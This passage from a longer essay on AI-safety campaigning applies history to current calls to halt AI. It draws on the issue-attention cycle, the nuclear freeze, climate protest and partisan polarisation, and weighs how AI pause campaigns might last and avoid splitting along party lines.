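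But the same arithmetic could justify banning almost anything. An opponent of GM crops in 1999 could have imagined a tiny chance of ecological collapse and concluded that the crops should be banned. Wesseler and Zilberman cite a philosopher's comparison of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The standard objection is that another god might punish you for choosing the wrong one. An AI halt could likewise raise the risk, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer. So campaigners need evidence both that the risk exists and that a halt would lower it.

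AI campaigners also need to say when the halt would end. A statement organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support. This at least sets a condition for lifting the ban, and it doesn't require certainty. GM food met the scientific half of a similar test by 2016, but most of the groups that had opposed it still did. AI campaigners could make their promise more believable by naming the evidence they would accept, such as outside researchers repeatedly predicting how a new model will behave before they test it.

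## Lasting after public attention peaks

If a campaign promises to drop its demand once outsiders can predict how new AI models behave, it has to survive long enough to keep that promise. Most earlier movements struggled to last even a few years after their largest protests.

### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages:

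1. Something is badly wrong, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often because millions of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject or get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually entering its own second stage.
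5. The issue gets only occasional attention, but agencies and programs that began during the second stage mostly carry on.

Downs didn't think every problem goes through this cycle. The ones that do tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population in his examples. They come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also aren't exciting in themselves, so television networks lose interest once the riots stop.

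The environment was his main example, but as the conservative blog Power Line has pointed out, he expected it to hold attention longer than most issues. Pollution affected nearly everyone, and people could blame it on a few rich companies.

Downs based his idea on impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or closed part of itself. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defense and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. That comparison wasn't possible for the environment, because activity there peaked at the end of the data. Counting reorganizations is also a crude way to measure whether anyone cares about an agency's work.

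Polls on the environment show a similar pattern. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of about ten years of surveys, found that pollution had mostly dropped off Americans' lists of the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had lasted. Clifford and Lowe's *The Countryside in 1980* (1980) reported the same of Britain.

Public attention later returned. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows recalled a reporter asking in about 1986 where all the environmentalists had gone. She answered, "We've been here all along." Two years later, after a very hot summer, the environment was on magazine covers again.

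### Why the nuclear freeze faded

Meyer argues that movements shrink when the government seems able to manage the problem, even if their demands go unmet, because a huge protest then looks less necessary. He thinks Downs missed this.

The nuclear freeze fits this better than it fits boredom. In November 1983, three weeks after the Senate voted down the freeze, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. People were still frightened when the campaign began to lose. It is also hard to see what sacrifice would have put them off, since a freeze would have saved money. (Its opponents would have said that the cost was a weaker position against the Soviet Union.)

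The government changed more than the public did. Reagan softened his language in early 1984 and was reelected that November. Arms talks resumed in March 1985, and in November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". People who had marched in 1982 because Reagan seemed to think a nuclear war could be fought and won now had less reason to march, even though both countries were still building nuclear weapons.

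The freeze campaign's funding shrank along with its crowds, which was one reason it merged with SANE in 1987. SANE brought a national membership and lobbyists, and the freeze campaign brought local groups. The combined organization still exists as Peace Action, but it has never drawn crowds like those of 1982.

### Climate protest after 2019

The pandemic halted the climate movement's street protests in the spring of 2020, only months after the largest school strikes. Public concern about the climate peaked later. In YouGov's regular British poll, the share of people naming the environment as one of the country's top three problems rose from 27 percent in June 2019 to about 40 percent in November 2021, during the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. By 2025 it was usually below 20 percent.

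Much of that decline came as energy and food prices jumped in 2022, which looks like Downs's fourth stage, with a newer problem taking attention from an older one. But the House of Commons had also declared a climate emergency in 2019, and a net-zero target was now law, so a protester could reasonably think that politicians were already dealing with climate change.

In June 2019 a Conservative government got the UK's 2050 net-zero target through the House of Commons without a formal vote. The parties had split by October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the law that contains the target.

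A campaign that is losing people needs to know why, because the remedies differ.

| Why the cause is fading | Sign to look for | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The public has tired of it | Fewer people call it a top problem, but their opinions haven't changed | Keep a small organization going until the next event |
| The government has adopted its language | Officials use the campaign's words and grant part of the demand | Have a specific second demand ready |
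| One party has taken it over | The two parties' voters move apart | Find allies in the other party |

### How American environmentalism became partisan

The US Senate passed the Clean Air Act unanimously in 1970. The Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, passed in 2022 with no Republican votes, and a Republican Congress repealed much of it three years later.

Jeffrey Heninger studied this change for AI Impacts and drew lessons from it in *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. He argues that the split was avoidable. Environmentalism had support from both American parties in the 1980s, and it still has cross-party support in parts of Europe and East Asia. But American climate campaigners allied themselves with rising Democrats, above all Al Gore, and did not seek out rising Republicans as well.

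Two badly designed proposals made things worse. The first was President Clinton's 1993 BTU tax, which would have taxed energy instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favored industries. It failed, and Newt Gingrich's Republicans, who had opposed it, won the House the next year. The second was the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining an agreement of that kind.

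Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists. But in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate skepticism, so he thinks campaigners still had time to win over other think tanks. He suggests that even in 2006, Gore could have made his climate documentary less divisive by working with a Republican such as John McCain.

Environmentalism became a Democratic cause, which made environmental laws harder to pass without making the movement more popular. Presidents also kept undoing each other's climate policies. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

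He mainly advises other movements to build alliances in both parties, and to keep trying after a split has begun. He also tells them to stay out of unrelated disputes, because more people agree with a group about the environment alone than about the environment, abortion and Israel. Local campaigns help too, because local politics is less partisan.

Heninger warns that it is risky to learn too much from one case, and the British experience supports that warning. British climate campaigners had allies in both main parties, and only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008, but the Conservative leadership later turned against it. Still, the agreement lasted about 17 years, and most AI campaigners would be very happy with one that lasted as long.

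Meyer also argues that because American politics is now so polarized, winning one party's support probably creates opposition in the other. An AI campaign that recruits a famous Democrat, for example, may lose Republicans before it has tried to persuade them.

### Left and right in the AI campaigns

So far, American voters haven't divided over AI the way they did over the climate. In Pew's surveys, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent. The gap closed because many more Democrats became concerned.

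*Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, suggests how the parties might split over AI. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 4 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Another 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure. If Trump took a firm position, many of them would probably follow it.

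China is the issue most likely to divide Americans on AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. They were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind China, and Trump's voters cared particularly about keeping the lead.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI in mid-September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. A week after that, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with Democrats and that 71 percent of those polled preferred candidates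 who wanted stricter AI guardrails. The pollsters asked different questions, which may explain much of the disagreement.

The campaign groups are less politically mixed than the voters. Gold reported that Humans First calls its program an "America First AI Policy". On the other side, Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold (2026), *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

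Some organizations work across that divide. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, issued in March 2026, has the support of the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, the actors' union and PauseAI. The American Federation of Teachers, a large union, also signed it.

The same union also helps fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Gage puts the PAC in a faction that wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. Public First, the network Anthropic backs, wants both parties to take up the issue and supported candidates in both.

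It would be a mistake to give up on Republicans because of the midterms alone, although the results seemed to reward the partisan approach. Gage reports that Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. The two PACs in the more partisan faction claimed that all 11 of their targets were defeated, though this counts one senator twice because both PACs targeted him or her. Nine of the ten opponents were Republicans. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and many of those Republicans might have lost whatever they thought about AI.

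Conservative AI campaigners also face attacks from their own side. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) accused them of being a front. Six days earlier, Public First Action had announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million, so a conservative could fairly ask who was paying for the project.

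Outside money can pay for buses and advertisements, but it doesn't explain why 73 percent of Republicans want safety first. In 1982, Reagan similarly accused nuclear freeze supporters of acting under outside influence, and his charge was also based on a real but small effort to influence them. Groups that publish their donors' names can answer such charges more easily.

Conservatives who distrust AI don't necessarily want a freeze, either. Rasley, in *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, would be much less skeptical of a model that held the Bible and the Constitution among its highest values. A company could meet that demand by training a different AI.

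### What keeps a campaign going

Meyer points out that long campaigns depend on professional organizations, starting with the Federation of American Scientists. Paid staff can keep a mailing list, brief new legislators and take reporters' calls. But a well-funded group becomes resistant to change. Local chapters can act without much money, but find it hard to change their demands quickly.

Laws also help a movement last by giving it something to defend. When Reagan's appointees tried to weaken environmental rules in the early 1980s, the Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled. Without defenders, a law is less secure than the fifth stage of Downs's cycle implies. His example of an institution that outlasted public interest was the Office of Economic Opportunity, President Johnson's antipoverty agency. President Nixon began dismantling it in 1973, the year after Downs's article was published.

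AI campaigners already have some of what could help their movement last after public attention peaks. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a chief executive and more than 50 member organizations. Hundreds of local groups oppose data centers. Campaigners also have state AI laws to protect, because the industry's largest political network wants a single federal law to override them.

Their funding is less secure. Much of it comes from Anthropic and from people who work at AI companies, so a fall in AI shares could cut campaign budgets just when politicians were most willing to regulate. Those donors may also be reluctant to fund campaigns for a freeze that would hurt their own companies.

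### Does AI fit the cycle?

AI easily meets one of Downs's conditions, since about half of American adults use chatbots and a few companies make fortunes from them. It may not meet the condition that only a minority suffers, since extinction would kill everyone and job losses could be widespread. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that in September, 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. That share is already well above 15 percent, although it measures fear of job loss rather than actual losses.

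AI also keeps giving reporters something new to cover. Companies release a new model every few months, whereas nuclear weapons looked much the same in 1985 as they had in 1982. This may be why Americans have stayed as worried in Pew's surveys as they were in 2023. In October, 64 percent told another pollster that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)).

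But the cycle is about priorities, and people can worry about an issue for years without making it a priority. Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters ranked the economy, healthcare and the Iran war highest before the midterms. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described a survey in which voters ranked living costs well ahead of AI. In an exit poll that Gage cites, by contrast, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, a voter can have several major factors, and concern about data centers is partly about electricity bills.

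New models can also renew attention without helping a campaign. A release usually comes with a product that people want to try. People may also stop listening after enough frightening announcements with no disaster.

For now, AI campaigners probably have less to fear from public boredom than from voters concluding that somebody is already dealing with the problem, as happened with the nuclear freeze movement. The biggest labs have endorsed slower development, and Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails" with China. If this reassures voters, protests could shrink while companies continue to train new models.

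Irreplaceable's schedule leaves little room for public attention to fade. The nuclear freeze campaign went from its first ballot victory to its defeat in the Senate in three years. Irreplaceable started in August 2026 and wants binding rules by January 2030, so it has to hold people's attention for almost three and a half years.
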